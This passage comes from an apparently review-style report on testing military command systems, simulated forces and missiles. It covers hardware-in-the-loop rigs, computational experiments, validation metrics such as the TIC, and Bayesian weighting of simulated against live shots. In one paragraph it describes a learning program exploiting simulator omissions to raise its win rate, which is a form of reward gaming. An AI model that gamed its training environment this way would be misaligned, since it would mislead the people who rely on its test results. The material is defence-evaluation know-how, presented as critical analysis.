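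Smaller prototypes have produced more results. Zhang Dong, Wang Hongtao and colleagues (2022), in *固定翼无人机集群虚实结合半实物仿真系统的设计与实现*, built a system for testing swarms of fixed-wing drones and ran it in typical scenarios. The flight controllers, data links and planning computers are real, and the aircraft are simulated. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Design of the Autonomous Navigation Test System for Unmanned Surface Vehicle*, simulate an unmanned boat's surroundings and sensors but use a real propulsion system and real water, because they think purely virtual tests don't reproduce a boat's motion realistically. The system keeps the real boat and its digital twin in the same position and attitude. Their evidence that the system works comes from a simulation experiment rather than a sea trial.

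Each team used real hardware for the parts that mattered most to its question. The swarm system is better suited to testing whether real planning computers can cooperate over real radios, and the boat system to testing whether a sensible steering command produces a sensible turn. Neither system includes an enemy that learns, and neither team describes retesting its machine after revising it. A first trial of a parallel battlefield could add both on a similar scale, with one vehicle, one opponent that retrains between rounds, and a repeat of the tests after one software update.

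## Computational experiments for evaluating command systems and simulated forces

A command system is the software, networks and staff that gather reports from units in the field, build a picture of the battle and turn a commander's decisions into orders. Testers on a range can measure how quickly it delivers a message or how many targets it tracks at once. They cannot fully test whether it helps an army win, because that depends on hundreds of units carrying out its orders against an enemy trying to stop them, and only a real war would fully reproduce those conditions.

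Testers can connect the command system to simulated forces and run a computational experiment. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) say in *Research on digital twin for command and control system* that command systems are difficult to model because they consist mainly of software and combine people with machines. The people are probably the bigger obstacle for testing, since testers can connect the real software to a simulated battle. Running a six-hour battle 2,000 times with a real staff would take 500 days without a break, so testers have to simulate the staff in most runs.

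### Artificial combat societies

An artificial combat society is a population of simulated units, each with its own rules for what it perceives, how it responds to orders, when its morale breaks and perhaps how it learns. Programmers write these rules, and the result of the battle arises from the units' interaction, much as traffic jams arise in ACP's artificial districts.

Xue, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Experiments*, a review co-written by Fei-Yue Wang, describe each member of an artificial society with six elements:

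*Agent = ⟨R, Sₜ, Eₜ, Yₜ, Vₜ, N⟩*

For a simulated tank platoon, *R* covers what stays fixed, such as the type of tank, and *Sₜ* covers what changes, such as ammunition and morale. *Eₜ* is the set of events the platoon has noticed, such as a new order or a near miss. *Yₜ* is the rule it uses to decide, *Vₜ* is the set of actions it can take, and *N* is the set of limits on it, such as a boundary it must not cross. If the platoon learns, *Yₜ* changes during the battle.

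Small changes to the morale rules of simulated units can have large effects. Suppose ten platoons come under shellfire. The first withdraws regardless of the others, the second withdraws once one platoon has gone, the third once two have gone, and so on, until all ten have left. If the second platoon instead waits until two others have gone, only the first withdraws. The outcome depends on a single number in one platoon's morale rule, which nobody can measure accurately in peacetime.

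Xue and colleagues trace the method to the cellular automata of the 1950s (grids of cells that each follow simple rules) and to work on artificial societies at RAND in 1991. Wang brought these ideas together as computational experiments in 2004. Cui, Zheng and colleagues write in *Researches and Applications of Computational Experiments* that by 2013 the method showed promise in public security, e-commerce and financial markets. Xue and colleagues also list war simulation as an application, but none of the nine cases they describe in detail evaluates a command system. The closest is RebeLand, an American model of an island state where government troops may have to fight rebels. Researchers use it to study what makes a state fail.

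Chen, Qiu and Wang (2017) proposed using ACP for joint combat experiments, in which several services fight together. Their paper, *Intelligent ACP Based Experimental Approach*, proposes strengthening ACP with big data, machine learning and game theory. In a combat society, machine learning could replace some hand-written rules, and game theory could help each side find its best reply to the other. The paper considers joint combat only as a possibility. The applications it reports are in civil safety: evacuations, online opinion and the security of chemical industrial parks.

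In *Research on Experimental Method of Joint Operation Simulation*, Ma, Yang and Wu (2021) found that existing experiments on joint operations mainly served equipment evaluation and were little help in studying how to fight. They proposed a framework in which people and machines share the work of the experiment.

### A worked example

The following example design uses invented numbers. An enemy column is driving towards a bridge, and a brigade's artillery has six hours to stop it. Under the old command system, staff officers choose which battery fires at each target, while a program chooses under the new one. The testers vary three factors, each with two levels.

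| Factor | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Command system | Old | New |
| Jamming | Light, with 5 per cent of messages lost | Heavy, with 40 per cent lost |
| Enemy column | Stays on the road | Splits up and crosses the fields |

This gives 2³ = 8 combinations. The testers run each one 250 times, for a total of 2,000 battles, and give every run a different random seed. The seed is a number that starts the program's sequence of random draws, which determine, for example, whether a shell hits. The testers record the seeds so that they can replay any puzzling battle exactly.

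The main outcome measure is the share of battles in which the artillery stops the column. The testers also record the time from sighting a target to firing at it, and the brigade's losses, because a system that stops the column at a ruinous cost is not much of an improvement. Averaged over the enemy's two tactics, the success rates are:

| Command system | Light jamming | Heavy jamming |
|---|---|---|
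| Old | 60% | 50% |
| New | 80% | 40% |

The new system adds 20 percentage points under light jamming but costs 10 under heavy jamming. The interaction between the two factors is the difference between these effects:

*(40 − 50) − (80 − 60) = −30 points*

If jamming did not affect the new system's advantage, the interaction would be about zero. Each success rate comes from 500 battles, which gives the interaction a 95 per cent range of about −38 to −22, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Engineers could then look for the cause, which may be that the program waits for each battery to confirm an order before it assigns the next target.

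Testers who looked only at the average would miss this. Averaged over both levels of jamming, the new system gains 5 points, with a range of about 1 to 9, which looks like a small but real improvement. Changing one factor at a time would also mislead them. Starting from the old system under light jamming, they would find that the new system adds 20 points and heavy jamming subtracts 10. They would then expect a success rate of 70 per cent with both, but the actual rate is 40 per cent.

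Xue and colleagues recommend varying all the factors together for this reason. Designs that test only some of the combinations, such as Zhou's orthogonal tables, need fewer runs, but they assume that factors interact little or not at all, which the review warns is rarely true of complex models. Ten factors with two levels each make 1,024 combinations, or 256,000 battles at 250 runs per combination. A fast simulation could run them all, so testers with enough computing power may not need a partial design.

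### How many battles are enough

Experimenters often choose the number of runs from experience, which can waste computing time or leave the answer too rough. Zhao and Zhou (2019), in *Optimal Control Methods of Experiment Times in System-of-Systems Combat Computer Simulation*, propose checking the precision after each run and stopping when it is good enough. To estimate a success rate *p* to within 5 per cent of its own value, with 90 per cent confidence, testers need about

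*n = (1.645 / 0.05)² × (1 − p) / p ≈ 1,082 × (1 − p) / p*

runs. That is 1,082 runs if the force wins half its battles and 9,742 if it wins a tenth of them.

A run of early wins can make the program stop too soon. If a force that wins 90 per cent of its battles happens to win the first 15, the results show no variation, and the program may stop and report a success rate of 100 per cent. In Zhao and Zhou's tests on artificial data with a true success rate of 0.9, the basic rule achieved the required precision only 72 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 90 per cent. Requiring at least 120 runs raised this to 94 per cent.

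Their use of relative error makes the required number of runs depend on whether testers count wins or losses. For a force that wins 10 per cent of its battles and loses the rest, testers need 9,742 runs if they count wins but only 120 if they count losses. A fixed margin, such as four percentage points either way, would avoid this discrepancy.

### Grading the simulated forces

An experiment like this also needs a competent opponent. In *Design and Implementation of Armored Equipment Combat Experiment*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe a working system for evaluating armoured equipment, built at the Army Academy of Armored Forces. They modelled the units' actions in two ways, by scripting them in diagrams and by reinforcement learning, and found that the units trained by reinforcement learning were more intelligent and responded better to an opponent. This result is evidence that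 the choice of behaviour model matters, since a tank may perform much less impressively against trained units than against scripted ones. Dai, Dong and colleagues also treat the result as confirmation that the system is reliable, but it is weaker evidence for that.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a nine-level scale for grading virtual forces, based on an index system they call "4M". Its four parts are task completion effectiveness, cognitive effectiveness, cognitive adaptability and cognitive efficiency. Testers place the force in a changing combat scenario designed to provoke intelligent behaviour, then collect data on how it responds, calculate the indicators and assess its level.

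For a simulated platoon that drives into an ambush, the four parts might cover whether it still reaches its objective, whether it recognises the ambush, whether it takes another route next time, and how quickly it decides. Liu and colleagues also compare three ways of running such an experiment and demonstrate the method in a case study. The abstract gives no scores from the case study, so the study is evidence that testers can carry out the procedure, but it offers little evidence on whether the levels are accurate. Experienced officers could check the levels by fighting simulated forces rated at levels 4 and 7 without knowing which was which. If the levels are accurate, the officers should lose more often to the level 7 force.

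Even an accurate scale would measure a simulated force's intelligence rather than its realism. Real armies are sometimes badly led, and a highly intelligent simulated force would be a poor model of an army that keeps attacking along the same road. Testers probably need both highly intelligent opponents and realistic ones.

### The circularity problem

A test of a command system against simulated opponents is only as good as those opponents. In the worked example, the new system's 80 per cent success rate under light jamming might combine 95 per cent against a column that stays on the road with 65 per cent against one that splits up. If the old system scored 62 and 58 per cent, most of the improvement depends on the enemy staying on the road. With 250 battles for each system, the 7-point gain against the column that splits up could easily be due to chance. The experiment also provides no information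 about performance against an enemy who sends a decoy column first, because no simulated opponent did this.

Missing rules cause similar problems. *AGAMOTTO* (2026) describes a prototype that simulates the plans of small-unit leaders. Its simulator does not let troops take cover in buildings or call for artillery fire. The paper acknowledges that these omissions can alter outcomes, but argues that the results can still help with movement times, firing positions and planning for casualties. That is reasonable if the leader knows about the omissions and can allow for them.

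A learning system may exploit what its simulator leaves out. If nobody in the simulator can call for artillery fire, crowding troops together in the open is much less dangerous than in a real battle. Over thousands of practice battles, a program could learn to crowd its troops because doing so concentrates their fire and raises its win rate, but the same habit could be disastrous in a war. Testing the program in the simulator where it trained would not reveal the problem, because the test would also leave out artillery fire.

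Two voluntary standards published in November 2025 address parts of this. CICC's *Technical requirements for algorithms and models of intelligent wargaming systems* (2025) calls for penalising actions that break the rules, stalling and friendly fire, so that a program does not gain from loopholes, and for checking whether each order is allowed. These measures deal with loopholes that somebody has noticed, but crowding troops together is a legal move, so the check on orders would not stop it. CICC's *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system* (2025) requires the server to send each side only its own view of the battle. Otherwise, a program could win because it saw hidden enemy units rather than because it commanded well. Both standards cover wargames for defence education, emergency rescue and business, so they are not evidence of how the PLA officially evaluates command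 systems, although PLA institutions helped draft them.

Adding more models does not remove the circularity. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Assessment Method for MAV/UAV Collaborative Combat Effectiveness*, train a neural network on simulated battles involving mixed forces of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, then use it to assess plans and study which indicators matter most. This should give quick answers, but if the simulator exaggerates the value of a long-range missile, a network that accurately reproduces the simulator's results will exaggerate it too. Using a language model instead of the simulator to judge plans may be worse because, as *IFPV* (2026) warns, it may judge only whether a plan reads plausibly.

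### Varied opponents, human players and exercises

One response is to test against many different opponents. CICC's technical standard specifies more than 100 test cases at each intensity of fighting, and comparisons with rule-based programs, standard reinforcement learning and human experts. Testers could also include a language-model player, such as the one Wang and colleagues describe. Good opponents are hard to train, partly because wargames are asymmetric, as Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2023) note in *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame*. A Go program can practise against itself because both players have the same kind of stones, but a program that has learned to command a tank brigade has not necessarily learned to command the infantry defending against it.

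Using varied opponents keeps testers from relying on one opponent's habits, but none of those opponents can use decoys if the simulator doesn't include them. The standard also measures how well a program copes with unfamiliar scenarios by the variance of its performance score across scenarios. This is a weak measure, because a program that loses every battle by the same margin would get a perfect result. Testers should also report the average and worst scores.

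Human players can think of tactics that no programmer included, and CICC's standard requires trials with professional players after the simulated trials. People can also judge whether a simulated force behaves believably. Chen reports in *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* that experienced strategists failed to spot the machine when they dealt with AlphaWar, a wargame program from the Institute of Automation. The program trailed the best human players in coordinating units and using weapons. Passing for human is therefore a limited test of skill, and an even weaker test of whether a program fights like a foreign army, since the judges may never have faced one.

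In a computer wargame, players can make only the moves the program allows. Testers could partly address this limit by asking players after each game what they wanted to do but could not. If several say they would have sent a decoy column, the testers know what to add next. Asking would take very little effort and might reveal more missing factors than another thousand automatic runs.

Exercises provide evidence from outside the simulator against which its results can be compared. Xue and colleagues recommend combining computational experiments with other methods, such as case studies, role-playing games and controlled experiments, because no accepted procedure can fully validate the results by itself. They point out that a simulation produces a distribution of outcomes, of which only one is observed in reality. If the simulation predicts that the artillery will stop the column 80 per cent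 of the time, and the column gets through in an exercise, the prediction may still be right, because it implies a 20 per cent chance of failure. Five failures in five exercises would be strong evidence against the prediction, since the probability of that result would be about 1 in 3,000 if the prediction were true. However, few armies could afford to repeat a brigade exercise five times for one test.

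Testers can learn more from an exercise by checking events that happen often in the battle. One exercise might include 200 sightings of enemy vehicles. If the simulated staff take an average of four minutes to pass a sighting to a battery and the real staff take nine, the staff model needs correcting regardless of who won.

A simulated failure can also be easier to check than a simulated victory. To confirm that the new command system performs badly under heavy jamming, engineers could connect the real software to a few radios, discard 40 per cent of the messages and see whether orders stop.

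## Deciding how far a simulation can be believed

Testers who discard 40 per cent of a radio's messages check one prediction of a simulated battle. To rely on the other predictions, they need a more general way to judge the simulation's credibility, or how far they can trust its results for a stated purpose. Engineers usually divide this work into verification, validation and accreditation (校核、验证与确认).

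### Verification, validation and accreditation

Verification checks whether engineers built the model as intended. Suppose a vehicle simulator should use a friction value of 0.3 for packed snow, but a programmer types 3.0. The simulated vehicle will stop in a tenth of the proper distance. A colleague can find this mistake by comparing the program with its design, without testing a real vehicle.

Validation checks whether the model matches reality well enough for a particular purpose. A program may correctly apply the friction coefficient it was given, 0.3, when the real snow's is only 0.2, so the real vehicle needs 50% more distance to stop. That error matters a great deal when testing whether the vehicle hits a rock, but hardly at all when estimating fuel use.

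Accreditation is an authorized person or body's decision to accept the model for that purpose. It depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on the data. An official might reasonably let testers use the snow model to choose which trials to run, but not to replace any of them. *A survey on VV&A of large-scale simulations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) reviews the standards, frameworks and tools for all three activities.

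### Comparing simulated data with real data

Validation takes most of the effort because so little real-world data is available. In *Review of Simulation Model Validation Methods*, Li Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2019) classify validation methods and analyse the conditions in which each applies. They argue that validation has become much harder as simulations have grown more complex. Most methods use statistical tests, distances between time series, frequency analysis or expert scoring.

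A statistical test measures how unlikely the real data would be if the model were right. Suppose a simulated missile hits 360 times in 400 shots, or 90 per cent, and the real missile hits 7 times in 10. If the real missile's true hit rate were also 90 per cent, it would score 7 or fewer hits in 10 shots about 7 per cent of the time. Testers who reject a model only when that figure is below 5 per cent would keep this one.

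Passing a test with so few shots is weak evidence for a model. With ten shots, this rule rejects the model only if there are 6 or fewer hits. If the real rate were 70 per cent, that would happen 35 per cent of the time, so the test would usually miss an overestimate of 20 percentage points. With twenty shots, the test would detect it about three times in four. *Sample size determination method for credibility evaluation based on statistical power analysis* (Dong Guangling, He and colleagues, 2014) uses this kind of calculation to decide how many samples a credibility check needs.

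Many outputs are time series, such as a missile's height during its flight. A common distance measure is the Theil inequality coefficient (TIC):

*TIC = √mean((x − y)²) / [√mean(x²) + √mean(y²)]*

where *x* is the real series and *y* the simulated one. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the worst possible one. Suppose the real missile's height is 100, 102, 98 and 100 metres at four moments, and the simulated missile is always 3 metres higher. The TIC is about 0.015, which looks excellent. If testers measure height from the intended path, 100 metres up, the real values become 0, 2, −2 and 0, and the TIC rises to 0.63. The error is 3 metres in both cases. The correlation between the two series, another popular measure, is a perfect 1 in both cases, because correlation ignores a constant difference.

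Frequency analysis breaks a signal into slow and fast oscillations. It would show, for example, that a real missile wobbles twice a second and its model three times, which the average distance between their outputs might not make obvious. But a spectrum contains little information about timing, so a wobble that starts two seconds late can look correct. In *Validation and Selection of Simulation Model Based on the Feature Differences*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2014) therefore sort outputs into static, slowly changing and rapidly changing data, and give each type its own measure.

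Experts can also look at the two curves and grade their similarity. They notice things a formula ignores, such as a missile that turns before its target appears, but they get tired and disagree with each other. In *Complex simulation model validation method based on ensemble learning*, Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2018) train a group of classifiers to assign the grades instead. This makes it practical to grade large amounts of data, although people still have to decide what each grade means.

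### How small a difference a method can detect

These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Ning, an engineer at the Huayin Ordnance Test Center, compares them in *Study on validation resolution of digitized test simulation model validation method* (2025). Ning lists 14 measures in common use in a table and describes the usual pass marks as highly subjective.

Ning proposes rating each method by its resolution, the smallest difference it can detect. To find this, testers generate a series that stands for the real system, add a small error to make a "simulated" one, and increase the error until the method first rejects the match. In one experiment, the TIC and two other distance measures detected the error only when both the mean and the variance had shifted by about 1.2. A newer method, probability relational analysis, detected it at a shift of 0.2. Correlation and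 grey relational analysis, which compares the shapes of curves, never detected it.

The purpose of the simulation determines how small an error testers must be able to detect. For a target 2.3 metres square, Ning calculates that a missile with no systematic error and a spread of 0.70 metres hits about 81 per cent of the time. The hit rate rises to 85 per cent with a spread of 0.65 metres and falls to 77 per cent with a spread of 0.75 metres. Testers who want the hit rate to within about five percentage points therefore need a method that can detect an error of 0.05 metres in the spread.

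Ning then applied the idea to an anti-tank missile that follows a laser beam. An older simulation left out a misalignment between two axes and predicted much better guidance than real flight data showed. It still passed checks by grey relational analysis, the TIC and correlation, but it failed probability relational analysis. A new version that included measured misalignments passed probability relational analysis.

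The ranking of the methods is less certain, for two reasons. A method's resolution depends on its pass mark, a subjective choice that Ning wanted to make more rigorous. Ning also helped develop the top-ranked method.

*Research on simulation model validation method based on probability relational analysis* (Ning, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) deals with a common problem on test ranges, where testers have one live flight and many simulated ones. The method calculates the share of simulated flights that are lower than the live one at each moment. If 300 of 400 simulated missiles are lower than the real missile after two seconds, the value is 0.75. If the model is right, these values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a cluster near 0.95 suggests that the simulated missiles fly too low. Testers have to be careful about counting the values as separate evidence, because a missile that is high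 at 2.0 seconds will almost certainly be high at 2.1.

*GPR-based model validation method for small samples* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) deals with sets of 30 runs or fewer. The method fits a smooth curve with an uncertainty band to the real data and another to the simulated data, then compares the curves and the bands to produce a credibility score from 0 to 1. This uses scarce data efficiently, but with only three or four real flights, the band depends heavily on the assumptions behind the fit.

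All these comparisons are much less informative if engineers have already adjusted the model to match the same data, which is a risk when they correct it repeatedly, as Zhong and colleagues did. A team with ten live shots could use six to correct the model and reserve four to check it, though four shots are a very weak check.

### Combining many simulated shots with a few live ones

Once testers have some idea of how credible a simulation is, they can combine its results with those from live tests, giving the simulated results less weight. Range statisticians do this with Bayesian methods, which use data to update an initial belief about an unknown quantity, such as the missile's hit rate. For hits and misses, they usually describe the belief with a Beta distribution, written Beta(*A*, *B*), whose mean is *A*/(*A* + *B*). Under Beta(1, 1), every hit rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

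Suppose the simulation gives *s* successes in *n* trials and the live test gives *x* successes in *m*. The updated belief is

*Beta(1 + a·s + x, 1 + a·(n − s) + m − x)*

where *a* is a weight between 0 and 1, so that each simulated shot counts as *a* of a live one. The rule is a simple case of the power prior, which the aircraft-wing study used.

With 360 hits in 400 simulated shots and 7 hits in 10 live ones, the results are:

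| Weight *a* | Live shots the simulation is worth | Estimated hit rate | Probability that the true rate exceeds 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 66.7% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 84.6% | 83% |
| 1 | 400 | 89.3% | Almost 100% |

If the missile needs an estimated hit rate of at least 80 per cent, it fails at *a* = 0 and passes at *a* = 0.1. The verdict changes at *a* = 0.04, where the 400 simulated shots count as 16 live ones. Two honest testers who choose 0.03 and 0.05 will reach opposite verdicts from the same data, and probably no one can know a simulation's credibility that precisely.

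The live shots alone leave the true success rate uncertain. According to *Estimating analysis of least sample of microwave effects experiment*, which uses the same arithmetic in another field, 7 successes in 10 justify 80 per cent confidence only that the true rate is above about 51.6 per cent. This uncertainty makes it tempting to rely on simulated shots.

These combined methods are mostly proposals, at least for missile acceptance testing. *Design of Bayesian acceptance scheme for missile hit accuracy* describes the existing military standard, GJB 3400-1998, as a test that counts hits and misses. It suggests adding earlier information from several sources and distinguishing hits on different parts of the target. *Bayesian Inference of Hit Probability of Ammunition Based on Normal-Inverse Wishart Distribution* (2025) instead models where shots land as a two-dimensional normal distribution.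 This can extract more information from a few shots, because a miss by 10 centimetres is very different evidence about a missile from a miss by 10 metres.

### How researchers choose the weight

Some engineers use an inheritance factor, a number that expresses how far older or indirect data apply to the product under test. *基于混合先验分布的弹射弹Bayes可靠性估计* (Zhang Tianfei, Dong and colleagues, 2012) applies one to the explosive cartridge that fires a pilot's ejection seat. At 90 per cent confidence, its method gave a reliability of 0.9922, or about 8 failures in 1,000. A standard military method gave 0.978 (about 22 failures in 1,000), and a traditional Bayesian method gave 0.996 (about 4). The cartridge was the same, so the differences came from how the methods used the data. None of the three estimates reached the required 0.999.

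*Research on Reliability Evaluation Method for Fuse Based on Multi-source Information Fusion* combines an inheritance factor with an environment factor, which allows for differences between test and real conditions. The method converts results from simulated tests of a fuze into equivalent successes and failures, and needs fewer range shots than a classical method. In *Success Probability Assessment Based on Information Entropy*, Chen, Huang and Wang convert data from substitute tests according to how much information they contain. They warn that subjective information degrades Bayesian results.

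*Bayesian Sample Size Optimization Method for Integrated Test Design of Missile Hit Accuracy* (Dong Guangling, He and colleagues, 2015) explains why it is dangerous to use the simulation's credibility score as *a*. With a credibility of 0.9, 400 simulated shots would count as 360 live ones, and the estimate would look precise enough to make live firing seem unnecessary, even if the model was wrong.

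Dong Guangling and colleagues, some of them from the Baicheng Ordnance Test Center, therefore limit what a simulation can be worth. For the average point where missiles land, they value *n₀* simulated shots at

*nᵣ = 1 + σ²(n₀ − 1) / [σ² − (n₀ − 1) ln C]*

live shots, where *C* is the credibility and *σ* is the spread of the shots, assumed to be equal in simulation and reality. The weight is then *a = nᵣ/n₀*. With *C* at 0.9 and *σ* at 1.2, 80 simulated shots are worth 12.7 live ones, 400 are worth 14.2, and even a billion are worth no more than 14.7.

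The formula was not designed for counts of hits, but using its weight in the example shows how much the choice of weight affects the estimate. For the 400 simulated shots, *a* falls from 0.9 to about 0.036, and the estimated hit rate falls from 89.2 to 79.3 per cent, just below the requirement.

The limit is a good idea, but the formula's result depends on the units used, because it combines *σ²*, which has units, with the logarithm of *C*, which has none. With a spread of 1.2 metres, 400 simulated shots are worth 14 live ones, but if testers record the same spread as 120 centimetres, they are worth almost 399. Dividing the spread by the precision the testers need, in the same units, would fix this.

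Dong Guangling and colleagues also use the method to plan tests, with invented costs of $50 for a simulated shot and $2,000 for a live one. A conventional plan would need 16 live shots to reach their chosen precision. The cheapest combined plans are:

| Credibility | Simulated shots | Live shots | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 88 | 30 | $64,400 |
| 0.80 | 65 | 16 | $35,250 |
| 0.90 | 101 | 3 | $11,050 |
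| 0.95 | 25 | 2 | $5,250 |

Raising the simulation's credibility score from 0.8 to 0.9 saves 13 missiles, so a test range with a tight budget has a strong incentive to give its simulation the higher score. At 0.7, the test costs more with the simulation than with missiles alone. The team sensibly concludes that conventional testing may be better when simulated and real shots differ a lot.

An older paper from the National University of Defense Technology is unusually frank about these incentives. In *A Few Discussion of Samples, a Prior Information and Bayesian Statistical Decision*, Zhang, Zhang and Xie (2003) argue that Bayesian methods do not manage with less information, but transfer the burden from live shots to earlier information. The fewer shots testers fire, the more credible that information has to be. If a conventional plan needs *n\** shots and the testers omit *Δn* of them, the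 paper gives the necessary credibility as

*1 − exp(−C₀·Δn/n\*)*

where *C₀* is the total budget. With *C₀* set at 3 and *n\** at 10, omitting five shots calls for a credibility of 0.78, and omitting eight calls for 0.91. The formula assumes that spending money on earlier information reliably makes it more credible. That is doubtful, because a team can spend a lot on improving the wrong part of a model.

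Zhang and colleagues also report that developers and military users often argue about the threshold for accepting a missile's accuracy, since each side wants to reduce its own risk. The same argument could easily arise over *a*, the weight given to the simulation. A developer whose simulation predicts a 90 per cent hit rate will prefer a high weight, while a user who has seen three missiles miss will want a low one. They should agree on the weight before live firing begins. They also need to avoid using the same live shots both to show that the simulation is credible and to estimate the hit rate.

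### When simulated and live results conflict

Suppose the real missile hits only 3 times in 10. If the true rate were 90 per cent, a result that bad would happen about once in 100,000 tests, so something is almost certainly wrong with the simulation or the live trial. But the rule with *a* fixed at 0.1 averages the simulated and live results anyway, giving an estimated hit rate of 77 per cent.

The mixed Beta distributions in the cartridge and fuze studies can handle conflict better. In the usual form, the starting belief is

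*ρ·Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) + (1 − ρ)·Beta(1, 1)*

where *ρ* is the initial probability that the earlier data apply. Each new live result changes that probability. If *ρ* starts at 0.5, then 7 hits in 10 reduce it to 0.40 and the estimated hit rate is 76 per cent. With 3 hits in 10, it falls to about 0.0002 and the estimate is 33 per cent, so the method has almost completely discarded the simulation.

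That is safer than a fixed weight, but it still does not explain the conflict. The simulation may have left something out, as the anti-tank simulation left out the misalignment, or a faulty launcher may have spoiled the live trial. Testers should probably postpone the combined estimate until they know which. If they cannot find out, they could report the two results separately.

### Live trials needed to check a model

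Checking a simulation also requires live trials. In *Determination method of sample size for digital equipment performance evaluation*, Jia, Pan and Cheng (2026) address how many trials are needed. They divide a digital model into parts, list the outputs of each part, and assign every output an evaluation method and a type of test.

They apply this to a model of a tactical missile with six outputs, which need between 6 and 29 live trials each. For two of the outputs, the table gives a pair of rates that the trials apparently have to distinguish. Distinguishing 0.85 from 0.7 takes 29 trials, while 0.89 from 0.7 takes 21 because the difference is larger.

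The plan spreads these trials over up to four types of test. The output that needs 29 trials gets 35, with 7 of one type and 28 of another. The extra trials would make sense if each trial of the second type counted as about 0.79 of a full live trial. The study cites work by Dong Guangling and by Ning that discounts trials in this way. Four of the outputs each have 7 trials of the first type, perhaps because a single firing provides data on all of them.

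A programme that can afford only ten live missiles might need more than ten to validate the model meant to replace them. Investing in the model makes more sense if testers can reuse it for later versions of the missile, or if they can do much of the validation through cheaper trials of the missile's parts.

### Scoring a digital twin

T/CSFSIM 001, the 2025 standard for digital twins from 中国仿真学会, scores credibility out of 100. It applies to equipment in general, which it defines in terms of production and business, so it is not a military test procedure, though its drafters include two aircraft design institutes and a chemical defence institute of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences.

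The standard divides twins into three levels by what they can do. A level 1 twin receives data from the real object and simulates its structure, behaviour or control, which makes it close to a digital shadow. At level 2, data flow both ways, and the twin can predict the object's behaviour and control it remotely. A level 3 twin also makes its own decisions and continually adjusts how the object runs.

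Evaluators use 10 indicators at level 1, 14 at level 2 and all 17 at level 3. The indicators fall into five groups, with these suggested weights:

| Group | What evaluators measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic support | Computing resources, stored data, logs and documents | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Accurate output | Average and lowest accuracy and how long accuracy lasts; from level 2, also accuracy with noisy data and on other units | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
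| Fast response | Response time and errors in transmission | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Decisions | Accuracy of prediction and control; at level 3, also consistency | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Adaptability | Ability to take on extra work and new functions | – | – | 0.1 |

To measure accuracy, evaluators test the twin at evenly spaced loads across its operating range. The standard recommends ten loads, with 100 samples at each. Evaluators compare every output with a sensor reading and calculate the accuracy as 1 minus the TIC. If the lowest accuracy is below 0.9, or the twin does not stay accurate for as long as its users need, the whole accurate-output group scores zero. The fast-response group also scores zero if more than a tenth of the data packets or bits go wrong.

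The zero rule is a sensible safeguard because it stops good average accuracy from hiding one bad output. But a level 2 or level 3 twin that fails it could still get almost 70 of the 100 points from the other groups, and the standard sets no overall pass mark. Anyone who relies on a twin should look at the separate scores first.

Another problem with the TIC is that it depends on the point evaluators measure from. The simulated missile that flew 3 metres too high would have an accuracy of 0.985 if they measured height from the ground, but only 0.37 if they measured it from the intended path. The first figure passes easily, while the second reduces the group's score to zero. Evaluators could avoid this by also stating, in metres, the largest error they can accept.

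A few of the other indicators suit factories better than vehicles or weapons. The recommended limit for response time is 3 seconds. A vehicle moving at 10 metres a second travels 30 metres in that time. The consistency indicator measures whether a twin makes the same decision when evaluators repeat a task, so a twin that always chooses the same wrong route would receive the full score.

### Valid in one region, used in another

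A model can be accurate in the conditions where testers checked it and wrong elsewhere, and T/CSFSIM 001 offers limited protection against this. Suppose evaluators check a vehicle's twin at ten speeds between 5 and 15 metres a second on dry ground. The score doesn't measure the twin's accuracy at 25 metres a second or on snow, but the standard has no rule that reduces the score when someone uses the twin in those conditions. The standard's "generalisation" indicator measures accuracy on other units of the same model, such as ten vehicles from one production line, rather than accuracy in other conditions. The standard does require users to define their needs before the evaluation, so a careful user could ask for snow to be included.

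Jia and colleagues' table sets the number of trials for each output and type of test but does not divide them by the missile's operating conditions, so 29 trials in good weather would meet the requirement as well as 29 spread across the seasons.

The discounted Bayesian rule can be actively misleading here. Suppose half of the 400 simulated shots are by day and half by night, with 180 hits in each half, and all ten live shots are by day. With *a* at 0.1, the estimates are

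*day: (1 + 18 + 7) / (2 + 20 + 10) = 81 per cent*

*night: (1 + 18) / (2 + 20) = 86 per cent*

The missile appears to be better at night only because testers have fired no live shots then, so they have seen no misses. If they set *a* to 0 for night shots until they have some live ones, the estimate returns to Beta(1, 1), in which every hit rate is equally likely. This estimate is less convenient, but it more accurately reflects the lack of live evidence.

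Physics can justify trusting a model of a missile's flight at some ranges that testers have not checked, but it cannot justify extending the same trust to a learned rule. For learned software, testers would probably do better to give each region its own weight and to fire some of their ten live shots at night, even though this leaves fewer for the day. The official who accredits the model could then list the conditions that testers have checked and require new live trials before anyone uses the model outside those conditions.

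## How far simulated and mixed tests agree with reality

The most direct way to judge how far to trust simulated results is to run the same test in simulation and in reality and compare. Almost all public comparisons of this kind for autonomous machines come from civilian driving, so they are only indirect evidence about weapons.

Simulations can have three kinds of error. In a sensing error, the simulated camera or radar reports something different from the real one. In a motion error, the simulated vehicle responds differently to the same command. *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes a simulator in which a car could stop from 10 metres a second in less than 3.5 metres. That requires braking at more than 14 metres per second squared, whereas good tyres on a dry road manage about 10, which would stop the car in about 5 metres. In a behaviour error,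 the vehicle's overall behaviour differs, as when it stops before a rock in simulation but hits it in reality. Sensing and motion errors both contribute to behaviour errors, but they can also cancel out. For example, a simulated vehicle that detects the rock too late but brakes too well might stop where the real one would.

### Emergency braking at Chang'an University

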